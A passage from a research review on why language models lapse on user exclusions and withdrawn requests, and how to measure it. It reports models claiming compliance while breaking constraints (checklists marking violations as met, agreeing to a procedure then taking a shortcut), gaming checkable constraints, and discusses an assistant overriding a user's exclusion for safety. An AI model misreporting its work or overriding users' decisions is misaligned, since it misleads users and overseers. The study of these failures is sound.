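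Vasileva's explanation is that avoiding a forbidden word requires only a simple decision and no running count. The formula above suggests that most forbidden words may seldom have appeared anyway. The two explanations predict different results for a word the model would otherwise be very likely to use. The model should still avoid it easily if Vasileva is right, but it would no longer comply by accident.

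The chance of satisfying every constraint at once fell much faster, to 5.7% with eight constraints. Failures on different constraints were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.067, so Vasileva attributes this drop mainly to the chances of meeting each constraint multiplying together. The same should happen with a long list of bans, like those Lu and colleagues built up, so a user may see frequent lapses even though no single ban has become weaker.

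The same newer models took both kinds of test, and their results show that the number of instructions alone is a poor measure of difficulty. GPT-5.5 could include thousands of required words, but once Vasileva's prompts had seven constraints, it satisfied all of them in fewer than half the prompts. Counting sentences while ordering them by length is harder than adding another required word to a report.

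Instructions can also conflict. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, gave models up to ten instructions and found that increasing conflict between them was an important reason for the decline. Some of Vasileva's prompts contained constraints that no answer could satisfy together. When one constraint banned a letter and another required a word containing it, the models never kept the ban and included the word 73% of the time. When a ban on digits conflicted with a requirement for numbers adding up to a given total, they kept the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. Models therefore don't break the ban in every conflict, but a user who sees a lapse can check whether another instruction made the ban hard to keep.

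Adding tasks to a prompt seems to have little effect on whether models obey simple bans. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, added quiz questions, arithmetic or a text to summarise to prompts that already contained a task and a formatting instruction. Overall compliance fell by as much as 19.5 percentage points in the hardest condition. With one arithmetic problem added, compliance with instructions about how to end the answer fell by 17 to 50 points, depending on the model. Compliance with bans on particular words did not fall in o4-mini or DeepSeek-V3.1 and rose slightly in Llama 3.3 70B. Mittal suggests that this is because a ban applies at every token, whereas an instruction about the ending applies only after the model has written everything else. Mittal used only six prompts for each type of instruction, so the figures for bans are rough.

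Smaller models break simple bans fairly often. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided banned keywords in more than 99% of cases. Five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, did so in 75% to 91% of cases.

Kutomanov's own experiment is closer to a case where the model is strongly inclined to use what the user excluded, because the unwanted word is already in the text. The experiment gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. Since the text had no meaning, the rules couldn't conflict or help one another, and a program could check each replacement separately. From 642,430 checks, Kutomanov estimated that the model could handle about 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%. At the highest density of words to replace, the limit was 18 or 19. These numbers apply to one small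 model from 2024, but they show that a model can fail to make simple substitutions with far fewer than hundreds of instructions.

### Text that drops out of the context

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds this limit, the software may drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. If "no pandas" was in those turns and no summary includes it, the model no longer receives the instruction. It will then probably import pandas about as often as if the user had never mentioned the library.

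Summaries could easily cause this problem. A summary of the running example might correctly record that the program reads the sales table with `csv` but omit that the user had ruled out pandas. In the model's context, `csv` would then appear to be a detail of the existing code that the assistant is free to change. The opposite mistake is also possible, where a summary keeps a request but omits its withdrawal.

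If lost text is the cause, lapses should begin suddenly when the software shortens the context, and every instruction that was only in the missing part should fail at the same time. The model would also be unable to restate those instructions when asked, whereas a model that still has the text usually can. Repeating the exclusion after the cut should fully restore compliance if nothing else is wrong.

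*SEQUOR* provides some evidence that models get worse at following constraints over a conversation even when they can still see them. Its software dropped early turns when a conversation exceeded a model's limit, which could explain part of the decline for constraints given at the start. But accuracy also fell by 27% on average in the version with random additions and replacements, where every constraint in force came from the previous 15 turns. The researchers therefore don't think the limit can explain the decline in that version.

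### Requests that the user has withdrawn

Withdrawing a request creates a different problem, because the context then contains both the request and its cancellation. Kutomanov describes a simpler test by Wang and Sun, in which a model reads a stream of updates to named values and must report the latest value of each. Accuracy fell as the number of outdated values grew. Tracking more names in a text of the same length had a similar effect, so the length of the text wasn't the cause. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two names but was right less than 5% of the time with 46.

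Zhu tested whether models drop cancelled requests when writing code. In each scripted conversation, the user sets one of 67 small Python tasks and then asks for two, five or eight extra functions, one per message. The functions do nothing, so including one doesn't affect whether the program works. The user then cancels the second request by name, and a program checks whether the final code still defines that function. Since the cancellation is worded as a ban, defining the function also violates an exclusion.

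The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still defined the cancelled function:

| Timing of the cancellation | 2 requests | 5 requests | 8 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| After some unrelated messages | 1.1% | 23.8% | 40.3% |
| Immediately | 0.7% | 10.5% | 30.4% |

The two stronger models, Qwen3-max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in 600 and 594 answers respectively, so the true rate for each is probably below 0.5%. This kind of relapse may therefore be mainly a problem of small models, although harder tasks could cause it in larger ones.

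The small model seemed to keep track of its other instructions, since it satisfied the constraints still in force 98.3% of the time. With eight requests, seven of the functions were still wanted, so the model had to write a series of nearly identical functions and leave out one. It may have continued the pattern and written the withdrawn function too. This would explain why relapse rose with the number of requests, but Zhu didn't test it, for example by making the other requests unrelated.

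Zhu also varied how many messages came after the cancellation. The relapse rate was 23.3% directly after it and changed by only −1.7 percentage points between the shortest and longest delays (95% confidence interval −7.5 to 3.6). In many conversations, therefore, the cancellation had never taken full effect, rather than gradually losing its effect. Unrelated messages before the cancellation had a larger effect, as the table shows, perhaps because they separated it from the request it cancelled.

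The scripts contain only the user's messages, and the model writes code once, at the end, so it has no earlier answers from which to copy the function. Relapse may be more common in real sessions, where it does. The test used only Chinese prompts and Python tasks, and it followed conversations for at most eight turns after the cancellation.

### Keeping a record of what still applies

Zhu's remedy, ReBIND, records the user's requirements in a ledger outside the model. Each entry contains the requirement's wording and a program that checks whether an answer meets it. When the user withdraws a requirement, the software keeps the entry but adds a cancellation mark, which Zhu calls a *tombstone*. Before the model answers, the software compiles the entries still in force into a single numbered list. The model receives this list instead of the conversation, so neither the cancelled request nor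 its cancellation appears in the prompt.

With the compiled specification, Zhu found no relapses in 2,968 answers. But between 6.7% and 10.6% of the small model's answers were now in a form that the software couldn't read as code, and Zhu left these out of the relapse rate. Compilation also failed with Kimi K2.7 Code, which returned nothing in about 20% of cases even after Zhu raised its output limit.

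A cheaper option is to leave the conversation alone and add one sentence. Zhu compared two such notes with an irrelevant note of similar length, using the small model:

| What the model received | Relapse rate |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 13.5% |
| The conversation and an irrelevant note | 14.0% |
| The conversation and a note that the request had been cancelled | 8.7% |
| The conversation and a note that also described what was wanted instead | 4.7% |
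| The compiled specification | 0.0% |

The note about the cancellation removed about a third of the relapses. The irrelevant note had no such effect, so the content seems to matter, although one of Zhu's stricter statistical checks gave a borderline result. The note that described what was wanted, which instructed the model to keep the program lean and define no functions beyond those still required, removed about two thirds.

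Both notes name the cancelled function, so any harm from naming it again was smaller than the benefit of the reminder. The notes lowered Zhu's overall score by at most 1.3 percentage points, while the compiled specification lowered it by 3.4. With the specification, 6.0% of answers were unreadable, compared with 0.2% for the conversation alone. Even if every unreadable answer counted as a relapse, the specification would still have had a lower relapse rate than the conversation alone.

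Zhu then compared ways of using the ledger, each limited to three attempts and 4,000 tokens. When the model corrected its mistakes using reports from a checker that had no record of the cancellation, the relapse rate was 25.0%. It fell to 2.5% when the checker's report included cancelled requirements, and to zero with the compiled specification. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling the model that the function should no longer be there. Choosing a different repair for each type of failure brought no detectable improvement.

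In ordinary use, ReBIND used about 1.5 times as many tokens per task as the plain conversation. It can also estimate the risk of relapse before delivering an answer, by sampling the model's responses with and without a given instruction. When Zhu compared conversations that later relapsed with ones that didn't, the relapsing conversation had the higher estimate in about 90% of pairs. This sampling takes about 15 times as much computation as solving the task.

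A ledger can help less with an exclusion that still applies, because the exclusion has to stay in the prompt. The software can still place the exclusion next to the current request, state it once and check the finished code against it. Sometimes the software can also avoid naming the excluded option by asking for only the standard library, a requirement that Zhu's specifications include.

### Breaking constraints that are on record

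A written record of the constraints should prevent most late failures if forgetting causes them. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 816 scheduling, seating and logic puzzles. Each puzzle lasted four to ten turns, and the user added up to three constraints per turn, such as "Bob is not on Tuesday". The system extracted each new constraint and added it to a ledger, and a separate program checked whether the ledger was consistent and whether the model's answer satisfied it.

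Accuracy fell steeply as the constraints accumulated. Even with up to two attempts to repair each answer, gpt-oss-120b went from 93% correct at the first turn to 40% at the tenth. Between 98% and 100% of the errors that remained after repair were answers that violated a consistent ledger. For example, a system might correctly record that Bob was unavailable on Tuesday and still schedule him for that day. Kawada calls this *satisfiable drift* because the recorded constraints could all be satisfied together.

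That percentage is less surprising than it looks, because Kawada built the puzzles so that the true constraints never contradicted one another. A ledger could contradict itself only if the system had recorded something wrongly. Comparing prompts with and without the ledger is more useful, and it shows that repeating the constraints in the prompt was not enough to make the models much more accurate. Adding the ledger changed each model's overall accuracy by no more than about three percentage points, and it made two of the four models slightly less accurate.

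Kawada describes these failures as forgetting, but the models may have been unable to solve the puzzles. With repair, gpt-oss-120b got 87.2% of scheduling answers right and 36.3% of seating answers, although the scheduling puzzles ended with slightly more constraints. To seat people round a table, the model has to satisfy many restrictions at once, and it can remember them all and still fail to find an arrangement. Avoiding pandas is usually much easier, so the failure rate on these puzzles is weak evidence of how often models break a simple exclusion.

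The result still weakens the case for forgetting, as does other evidence. Kruthof found that models could accurately restate constraints they were breaking, and Zhu's small model often ignored a cancellation from the moment it arrived. Forgetting in the strict sense, where the model no longer has access to the exclusion, probably explains lapses mainly when the software has removed or badly summarised the text. Distance does appear to weaken instructions that remain in the context, since accuracy in *SEQUOR* fell with a single constraint and recovered when a new one arrived. Adding other instructions probably has little effect on a ban on a word the model is unlikely to use, but it could matter much more for a ban on a library or phrase the model already favours.

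## Sycophancy, pressure to improve and deliberate advice

Sycophancy is the least obvious explanation for lapses, because a model trained to win approval should readily obey a user who writes "no pandas".

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as affirming a user's beliefs, preferences or self-concept at the expense of honest, independent judgement. Using pandas after the user has ruled it out goes against a preference, so most research on sycophancy concerns a different problem. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, also found a difference between giving in to pressure and disregarding a user's choices. Under its ordinary prompt, eight models failed to resist pressure in an average of 33% of the relevant samples. But no model broke the rule "Respect the User's Choices" in more than three samples per run.

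Sycophancy could still cause lapses in at least three ways. A later demand for a more impressive program might outweigh the earlier ban. Graders might have rewarded fuller answers during training without checking what the user had excluded. The model might also falsely tell the user that it has complied, because users like to hear that.

### Pressure to improve a proposal

Kruthof's benchmark, DriftBench, comes closest to testing whether later demands outweigh earlier constraints. It contains 38 briefs for research projects in 24 fields. Each brief sets an objective, five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. Seven models wrote proposals under four conditions, which gave 2,116 runs for analysis:

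- The model wrote a single proposal.
- The conversation lasted six turns, and the user just wrote "Continue."
- The conversation lasted six turns, and the user made demands such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component."
- The user made the same demands, but the model also had to go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns.

In every condition, the system prompt told the model to keep track of the constraints and prefer simple designs.

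Judge models scored each final proposal from 0 to 4 on how well it kept to the hard constraints. A score below 4 means it stretched or violated at least one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored all the single proposals and all those written under pressure. The average was lower for proposals written under pressure, by about the same amount with both judges. It fell from 3.77 to 3.45 with Opus and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4, the stricter judge.

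The extra turns don't explain this fall. Scores were about 0.33 lower after six turns of demands than after six turns of "Continue.", and allowing for the length of the proposals barely changed the difference. Kruthof points out that "Continue." may itself act as mild pressure, because it invites the model to elaborate. If so, the comparison understates the effect of pressure.

Kruthof also had Opus score every turn for two of the models. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of runs scoring below 4 rose from 42.1% at the first turn to 78.9% at the second and 86.8% at the fifth. With GPT-5.4, which received the same demands, the share never exceeded 21.1%. Neither model changed suddenly when the user wrote "Continue." Gemini's jump at the second turn suggests that the demand itself mattered, since an instruction that faded with distance would lose its effect more gradually.

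### Restating a constraint while breaking it

Kruthof had the models restate the brief after each of the first five turns. The *knows-but-violates rate* is the share of runs under pressure in which the model restates the brief with at least 80% accuracy but its final proposal scores below 4. After Kruthof replaced some restatements that an output limit had cut short, every run under pressure met the accuracy threshold, so the rate equals the share of those runs whose final proposal scored below 4.

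| Model | Knows-but-violates rate, Opus 4.6 as judge | Knows-but-violates rate, GPT-5.4 as judge | Constraints not fully met, Opus 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
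| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

The rate ranges from 7.9% to 93.4% with Opus as judge and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as judge. GPT-5.4 did best under both judges, but which model did worst depends on the judge.

A run counts if it fails to fully meet even one constraint, so a high rate doesn't mean that a model ignored the brief. Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 93.4% but failed to fully meet only 15.2% of its constraints, or roughly one per proposal, since the briefs average about six constraints.

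Opus also rated most of these failures as mild. It gave a score of 3 to 91.1% of the runs counted in the rate, meaning that the proposal stretched a constraint without clearly violating it. But this share depends heavily on the judge's instructions. In a check on five of the models, a judge with a more sceptical prompt scored 87.0% of such runs below 3.

Human labels give a better idea of how serious the failures were. Four volunteers, including Kruthof, rated 109 of the proposals without knowing which model had written them or under what condition. By their ratings, pressure raised the share of proposals with at least one outright violation from 7.7% for single proposals to 36.6%.

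The rate also includes failures that would have happened without pressure. Flash-Lite already scored below 4 in 42.1% of its first proposals. In a small follow-up with programming tasks, it broke constraints in 16 of 20 runs under pressure and in 19 of 20 runs when it answered only once. The pressure evidently didn't cause those failures, and Kruthof doesn't claim that the main finding extends to code.

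Kruthof's results also cast doubt on whether pressure often makes models break exclusions. When Kruthof had Opus sort the hard constraints into eight types, models broke prohibitions least often, at 2.5%, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. The banned moves in the briefs are closer to a user's exclusions, but the knows-but-violates rate is based only on the hard constraints.

The difference between types may depend on what the user demands. Adding a component to a study usually costs money, so it conflicts with a budget, but it rarely requires something the brief forbids. If this is right, a demand for more features would lead a model to break "no pandas" mainly when pandas is the easiest way to add them. This is only a guess, because Kruthof did not detect a difference in how pressure affected the eight types.

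### Whether sycophancy explains the effect

Kruthof describes the pattern without claiming to know its mechanism. The models may follow the newer instruction when two conflict, respond sycophantically to the latest message, or produce whatever looks most impressive.

The models in DriftBench gave way to different degrees. This is compatible with sycophancy towards the latest message, although Kruthof argues that sycophancy would have made them all give way equally. Models differ in how sycophantic they are. In *FIGS*, the share of samples in which a model gave in to pressure ranged from 14% to 46%.

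The models may also have learned a reasonable rule and applied it too broadly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the assistant to ignore an instruction if a later message with the same authority contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. A request to "make it more novel" doesn't contradict a budget limit or make it irrelevant. A model that treated the limit as out of date would have misinterpreted the request, which is different from trying to please the user.

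The evidence from reminders is also inconclusive. Making the model review the brief reduced the knows-but-violates rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. In another variant, a second model named the broken constraints after each turn. Of the four models for which Kruthof gives results, only Flash-Lite clearly improved, by about 26 percentage points.

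A more direct test would put the demand for novelty in the original brief. If the models then broke just as many constraints, the cause would be the demand itself, not its position as the latest message. To isolate sycophancy, researchers could vary how much the user seems to care about novelty while keeping the task the same. I found no such tests from 2025 or 2026.

### Rewards that overlook exclusions

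Training could encourage a model to reintroduce excluded options even when nothing in the conversation does. If graders prefer programs with more features and don't check what the user excluded, the model could learn that adding features is rewarded more reliably than leaving them out. The goblin habit shows that a reward can spread behaviour nobody asked for, though no user had excluded goblins when that reward was applied.

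Graders can miss violations. The judges in the original DriftBench scoring gave a score of 2 or less to only 5 of the 30 proposals in which people had found a violation. A developer who used such scores as a training reward would often reinforce proposals that broke the brief. But Kruthof used the judges only to measure the models, and no study found for this report traces lapses to a reward of this kind.

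Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, offers a theoretical argument instead. Suppose that the reward R depends only on the text a model writes, while the user's benefit U also depends on the actions it takes. If a model with settings θ* earns the highest possible reward and its actions still vary, there are other settings θ† for which

R(θ†) = R(θ*) but U(θ†) > U(θ*).

A model that follows the user's procedure and one that only writes as if it did can earn the same reward. Shin's conclusion that a gap between following the procedure and appearing to follow it is inevitable is too strong. Models that follow the procedure can also earn the highest reward, so the argument shows only that such training fails to prevent the gap. The argument also applies less directly to pandas, because the import line appears in the text, where a grader could check for it.

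### Claiming to have complied

Shin also ran the closest available test of whether models promise to follow an instruction and then don't. Shin asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to check 50 files by opening each one individually, though they also had a tool that could read many files at once. With the plain version of the request, the models agreed to the procedure in at least 90% of sessions but never followed it. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then used the shortcut in all ten of its sessions.

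Shin then varied the wording. The table gives average compliance with the procedure:

| Model | Plain request | "Do NOT batch read" | Deadline tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% |

Explicitly excluding the shortcut raised compliance to at least 90% in four of the six models. However, mentioning a deadline worked slightly better on average, with 75% compliance compared with 66% for the exclusion. A deadline should make a shortcut more attractive, so the models may have been responding to almost any added emphasis rather than to the exclusion in particular.

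Shin calls this behaviour a form of sycophancy, but the experiments don't vary how much approval the model stands to gain. The models may have written an agreeable reply and then chosen the most convenient tool. Convenience seems to matter, because average compliance rose from zero to about 75% when Shin removed the tools that allowed the shortcut. But convenience can't be the whole explanation. In another task, the models had to hide personal data before analysing a file, and they skipped this step in 96% of sessions even though they had no batch tool.

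DriftBench provides further evidence of false claims. Its prompts asked the models to finish with a checklist of the constraints. A judge found 282 cases in which one of the five commercial models had stretched or violated a constraint. The models listed that constraint in up to 229 of these cases, marking it as met in 223 and as broken in none.

The models weren't necessarily hiding their failures. They may have considered a stretched constraint close enough, and they were no more critical of anything else in the checklists. Still, a user who relied on the checklist would think the proposal followed the brief. The comment in Zhu's example is misleading in the same way, because it wrongly states that a cancelled function was removed.

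A false claim matters most when the user can't see what the model did. Nine people read only the models' replies, and a majority missed each of the 15 sessions in which a model had followed Shin's procedure. Anyone who can read code can check it for a pandas import, but a user who tells an assistant not to open a certain folder needs a record of its actions to check whether it complied.

### Bringing an option back on purpose

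A model may also reintroduce an option because excluding it seems unwise or unsafe. For example, if a user asks for a script that tidies a database and adds "no backup step", the assistant could include a backup anyway because losing the data would be much worse than waiting for a copy.

OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely object to a request that seems to go against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. The assistant must also stay within the agreed scope of a task, even if going beyond it seems better for the user. If a wider scope would substantially improve the result, the assistant should say so and ask for approval. Under these rules, it can recommend a backup but shouldn't add one without permission.

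Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document says that Claude can voice concerns about how a user wants a bug fixed but should still try to fix it that way, because users have a right to make decisions within their own purview. It also says that Claude should be more wary of instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than of instructions that ask for more restraint. Most exclusions ask for restraint, so Claude should usually have little reason to resist them.

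The same document covers exclusions set by businesses that build products on Claude. An airline might tell its assistant not to discuss the weather, even if customers ask. Claude should assume there is a sensible reason, such as to avoid seeming to predict delays, and tell customers it can't discuss the subject. This deference has limits, such as when someone's life is at risk and Claude should give basic safety information whatever the business has instructed.

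Both companies also expect the assistant to say so when it doesn't do what the user asked. Askell and colleagues say that Claude may decline part of a task but shouldn't quietly deliver a weaker version. OpenAI wants the assistant to be forthright about any action that might surprise the user. Adding the backup step without mentioning it would therefore be worse than adding it openly, although both would override the user's decision.

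These documents describe the companies' aims, which the models don't always meet. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering the whole *Model Spec*. GPT-4o complied with 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking with 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87%. The test has too few prompts for each rule to show how often the models respect exclusions. OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* since the 2025 version. Its *Model Release Notes* for August 2026 mention clearer guidance on false premises, but no change to the rules on disagreeing with users.

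It is unclear how often models bring back an excluded option because they disagree with the user. In DriftBench, models explicitly tried to renegotiate a constraint in only 2 of the 282 cases in which they departed from one. Most of the departures gave the user no chance to accept or reject them, so they were not useful as advice.

### When to raise an excluded option

The main argument for raising an excluded option once is that the user may be missing a relevant fact. They might have ruled out pandas because they wrongly believe it can't read their files. If the model complies without mentioning that it can, they end up with a worse program and still hold the mistaken belief.

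Models seem inclined to stay silent in such cases. *Pander Score* (2026) tested 18 models and found that every one went along with doubtful claims more often when the claim was part of an instruction than when it came up in conversation. Scores for instructions ranged from 12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 84 for Grok-4-1-fast, with higher scores meaning more deference. In one example, a doctor who may have misread a patient's symptoms asks for a report supporting discharge, and the model should correct the mistake before it does harm.

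Some exclusions rest on a claim that could be wrong, such as "No pandas, because it can't read these files." The assistant can correct that claim if it is false. A bare "no pandas" may be just a preference. If so, the assistant has less reason to comment, unless the exclusion creates a problem the user probably hasn't foreseen, as when the data are in a format that only pandas can load.

The assistant can give the user what they asked for and still raise the point. It can write the program with `csv` and add a sentence about what pandas would have made easier. The user then has a working program and can ignore the advice. Listing pandas as one of several options would still be a lapse.

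Once the user has heard the reason and kept the exclusion, repeating the advice tells them nothing new. They have to read it and refuse again, and some may eventually give in only because they are tired of refusing. Askell and colleagues list unnecessary warnings and unrequested lecturing among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful. Repetition could also make an accidental lapse more likely, since each mention puts the excluded option's name back into the context.

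A change in circumstances can justify raising the option again. If the user of the database script later asks the assistant to delete old records permanently, a missing backup matters more. OpenAI asks the assistant to take particular care with actions that can't be undone, so it seems reasonable to ask about a backup once more before the deletion. If the user says no again, the assistant should leave the backup out.

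There is little sign so far that training models to disagree more readily makes them override users more often. When *FIGS* used a prompt that emphasised facts, the models' failures to resist pressure fell from 33% to 5%, while their failures to acknowledge what the user had told them rose from 5% to 20%. But they still broke the rule about respecting the user's choices in no more than three samples per run.

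## How to measure whether exclusions are respected

A sound test of whether a model respects exclusions compares its answers with and without the exclusion. A low lapse rate alone isn't enough, because the model may seldom use the excluded option anyway. The test also needs a clear definition of a lapse and a check that the answers are still useful.

### Comparing answers with and without the exclusion

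Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model respects "no pandas". They write two versions of a request for a program that summarises a sales table, identical except that only one includes the exclusion. Since the model picks tokens partly at random, they collect 100 answers to each version with the same settings. They then repeat the test with "no Polars", a library the model seldom uses.

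| Excluded library | Uses without the exclusion | Uses with the exclusion | Share of uses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 60 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 90% |
| Polars | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0% |

The share of uses that an exclusion removes is 1 − (rate with the exclusion / rate without it). The lapse rates are almost the same, at 6% and 5%, but the first exclusion removed most uses and the second had no visible effect.

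The second result doesn't prove that the exclusion did nothing. With 5 uses in 100 answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5%, the researcher would need about 900 answers to each version. Testing exclusions of things the model often uses therefore needs far fewer answers. Even a model with no lapses in 100 answers could have a true lapse rate of up to about 3%.

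The share of uses that an exclusion removes also depends on how often the model uses the option by default. Suppose another model uses pandas in 95 of 100 answers without the exclusion and 50 with it. The exclusion removed only 47% of uses, but it divided the odds of using pandas by 19. For the first model, it divided them by about 24. The exclusion was therefore about equally strong in both models, and the second lapses more mainly because its default is stronger. A user would still prefer the first model, so the researcher should report both rates, not only a summary.

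A test needs a range of requests, because some tasks call for pandas much more than others. Answers to the same request also tend to be similar, so 10 answers to each of 100 requests give less information than single answers to 1,000 requests. Confidence intervals have to account for this similarity, but those in the first version of Rana's *Semantic Gravity Wells* did not.

### Deciding what counts as a lapse

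The researcher should define a lapse before reading the answers. The narrowest definition covers only the exact word or library. *Don't Say It!* also counted close relatives of its forbidden words, and a test of "no pandas" could count variants such as Modin. If four of the 100 answers with the exclusion use Modin instead of pandas, and none of the answers without it use Modin, the broader definition raises the lapse rate from 6% to 10% and lowers the share removed from 90% to 83%.

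A test can be badly misleading if it treats mentioning an excluded option as using it. A program that only searches for the word "pandas" will count "This version doesn't use pandas" as a lapse. Models rarely write such a sentence unless someone has excluded pandas, so the error mainly affects answers to prompts that exclude it. This could even make a successful exclusion seem to backfire. It is safer to keep separate counts of answers that import the library, recommend it in the text, or only mention it.

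A program is better for checking precise rules. For example, Zhu's program checks whether the final code still defines a cancelled function. A judge model is more useful when the result depends on meaning, such as whether a paragraph recommends pandas or explains why the code avoids it.

### Checking that the answer is still useful

A model told not to use pandas can comply by refusing to write any code, so a test that checks only for pandas would count the refusal as a success. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* avoids this problem in its robot tests by counting an attempt as successful only if the robot completes the task and respects the exclusion. It also pairs each negated instruction with an affirmative one in the same scene. If a robot fails at both, it may lack the skill to do the task.

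Language models can also satisfy a constraint while neglecting the task. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to satisfy constraints that a program can check. Given a problem about flower prices and a list of words to include, the model wrote the words over and over and never solved the problem. When GPT-4.1 rated answers against the prompts with the constraints removed, it gave higher ratings to answers the model had written before this training.

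For the pandas example, the researcher can run each program on a set of tests and report the share that both avoid pandas and work. They should compare this with the share that work when nothing is excluded. If 90% of programs work without the exclusion and 60% work with it, the model is sometimes avoiding pandas by writing code that doesn't work.

### Forbidden words in IFEval and IFBench

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which made it common to use programs to check whether models follow instructions. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of instruction, including one that forbids chosen keywords and another that forbids commas. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions and PaLM 2 Small followed 55.8%, but these totals include instructions about length, format and language as well as exclusions.

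IFEval has strict and loose scoring. Loose scoring checks eight versions of an answer and passes it if any version passes. The versions are the original and copies with the Markdown asterisks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these removed. This helps when a model adds a harmless introduction such as "Sure, here it is:". Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring can also pass answers that break a rule about length.

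Loose scoring is a bigger problem for bans, because deleting text can remove a forbidden word but will almost never add one. Suppose "pandas" is forbidden and an answer consists only of code that begins with `import pandas as pd`. Once loose scoring deletes the first line, the remaining code may refer to the library only as `pd`, so the check would find no forbidden word. Strict scoring is therefore the better choice for exclusions, although it would still count a legitimate mention of the word as a violation.

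IFEval also has no baseline. Zhou and colleagues report how often models avoided forbidden words when told to, but not how often the words would have appeared without that instruction.

By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues argue that models had become too closely fitted to its 25 types of instruction. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction, but none of the new types forbids a chosen word. The closest are rules such as a limit on how many times any word can be repeated. A high score on IFBench is therefore weak evidence that a model respects exclusions.

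IFTrain, a companion set of 29 constraints for training models, includes a rule that forbids a word taken from the user's own request. This improves on banning an arbitrary word because a word from the request is more likely to appear by default, so avoiding it should be harder.

### How well judge models score single constraints

When no program can determine whether a lapse occurred, researchers often use a judge model. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such judges assess individual constraints. People labelled 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met by an answer. Seven models then judged the same answers, four of them both with and without reasoning, giving 11 sets of results.

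In one example, the instruction was to write two sentences without the letter "e", and the answer included "A fox hops near a lone tree." The correct label for that constraint is "no". A one-line program would label this constraint correctly every time, so there is no reason to use a judge.

The judges agreed with the human labels on 77% to 86% of constraints. The answers met 555 of the 653 constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as met would be right 85% of the time, and only three of the 11 results were better than that.

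Lee and colleagues therefore also report *macro-F1*. A label's F1 score combines how often the judge is correct when it uses the label with the share of the label's true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, so the rare labels count as much as the common one. The judge that always answers "yes" would score about 0.31. The real judges scored between 0.44 and 0.64, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest when it could reason first.

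All the judges were better at recognising when an answer met a constraint than when it broke one. They were worst at recognising partly met constraints, which most judges labelled "yes" more often than "partial". This is a concern for exclusions because researchers most need a judge for borderline cases, namely disguised variants and half-hearted recommendations.

A judge can also label the same material differently from one run to the next. When Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same material, the share of constraints with at least one changed label ranged from 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Haiku was the most consistent, but six of the other results had a higher macro-F1. Different judges may also disagree systematically, as the two in DriftBench did.

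Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a paired test. If it catches a share r of real lapses and wrongly flags a share f of other answers, a true rate t appears as

m = r × t + f × (1 − t), so t = (m − f) / (r − f).

If r is 0.8 and f is 0.05, the judge in the pandas example would report uses in 50% of answers without the exclusion and 9.5% with it. The exclusion would seem to remove 81% of uses instead of 90%, and about half of the reported lapses would be false alarms. To correct for this, people need to label a sample of answers from both versions. The sample should include extra answers the judge flagged, since 100 random answers with the exclusion would contain only about six real lapses.

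The form of the judge's task also matters. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) rejected an older test in which a judge picks the better of two answers, because the preferred answer may not follow the instruction. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) has judges assess each constraint separately, including in prompts that contain an earlier conversation. It then averages the results, so an answer that breaks one ban but meets four other constraints scores 0.8. A researcher studying exclusions should report the result for the ban separately.

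### Exclusions in search

An assistant may search for documents before it answers. If the search returns material about an option the user has excluded, that material enters the model's context and may make the model more likely to suggest that option.

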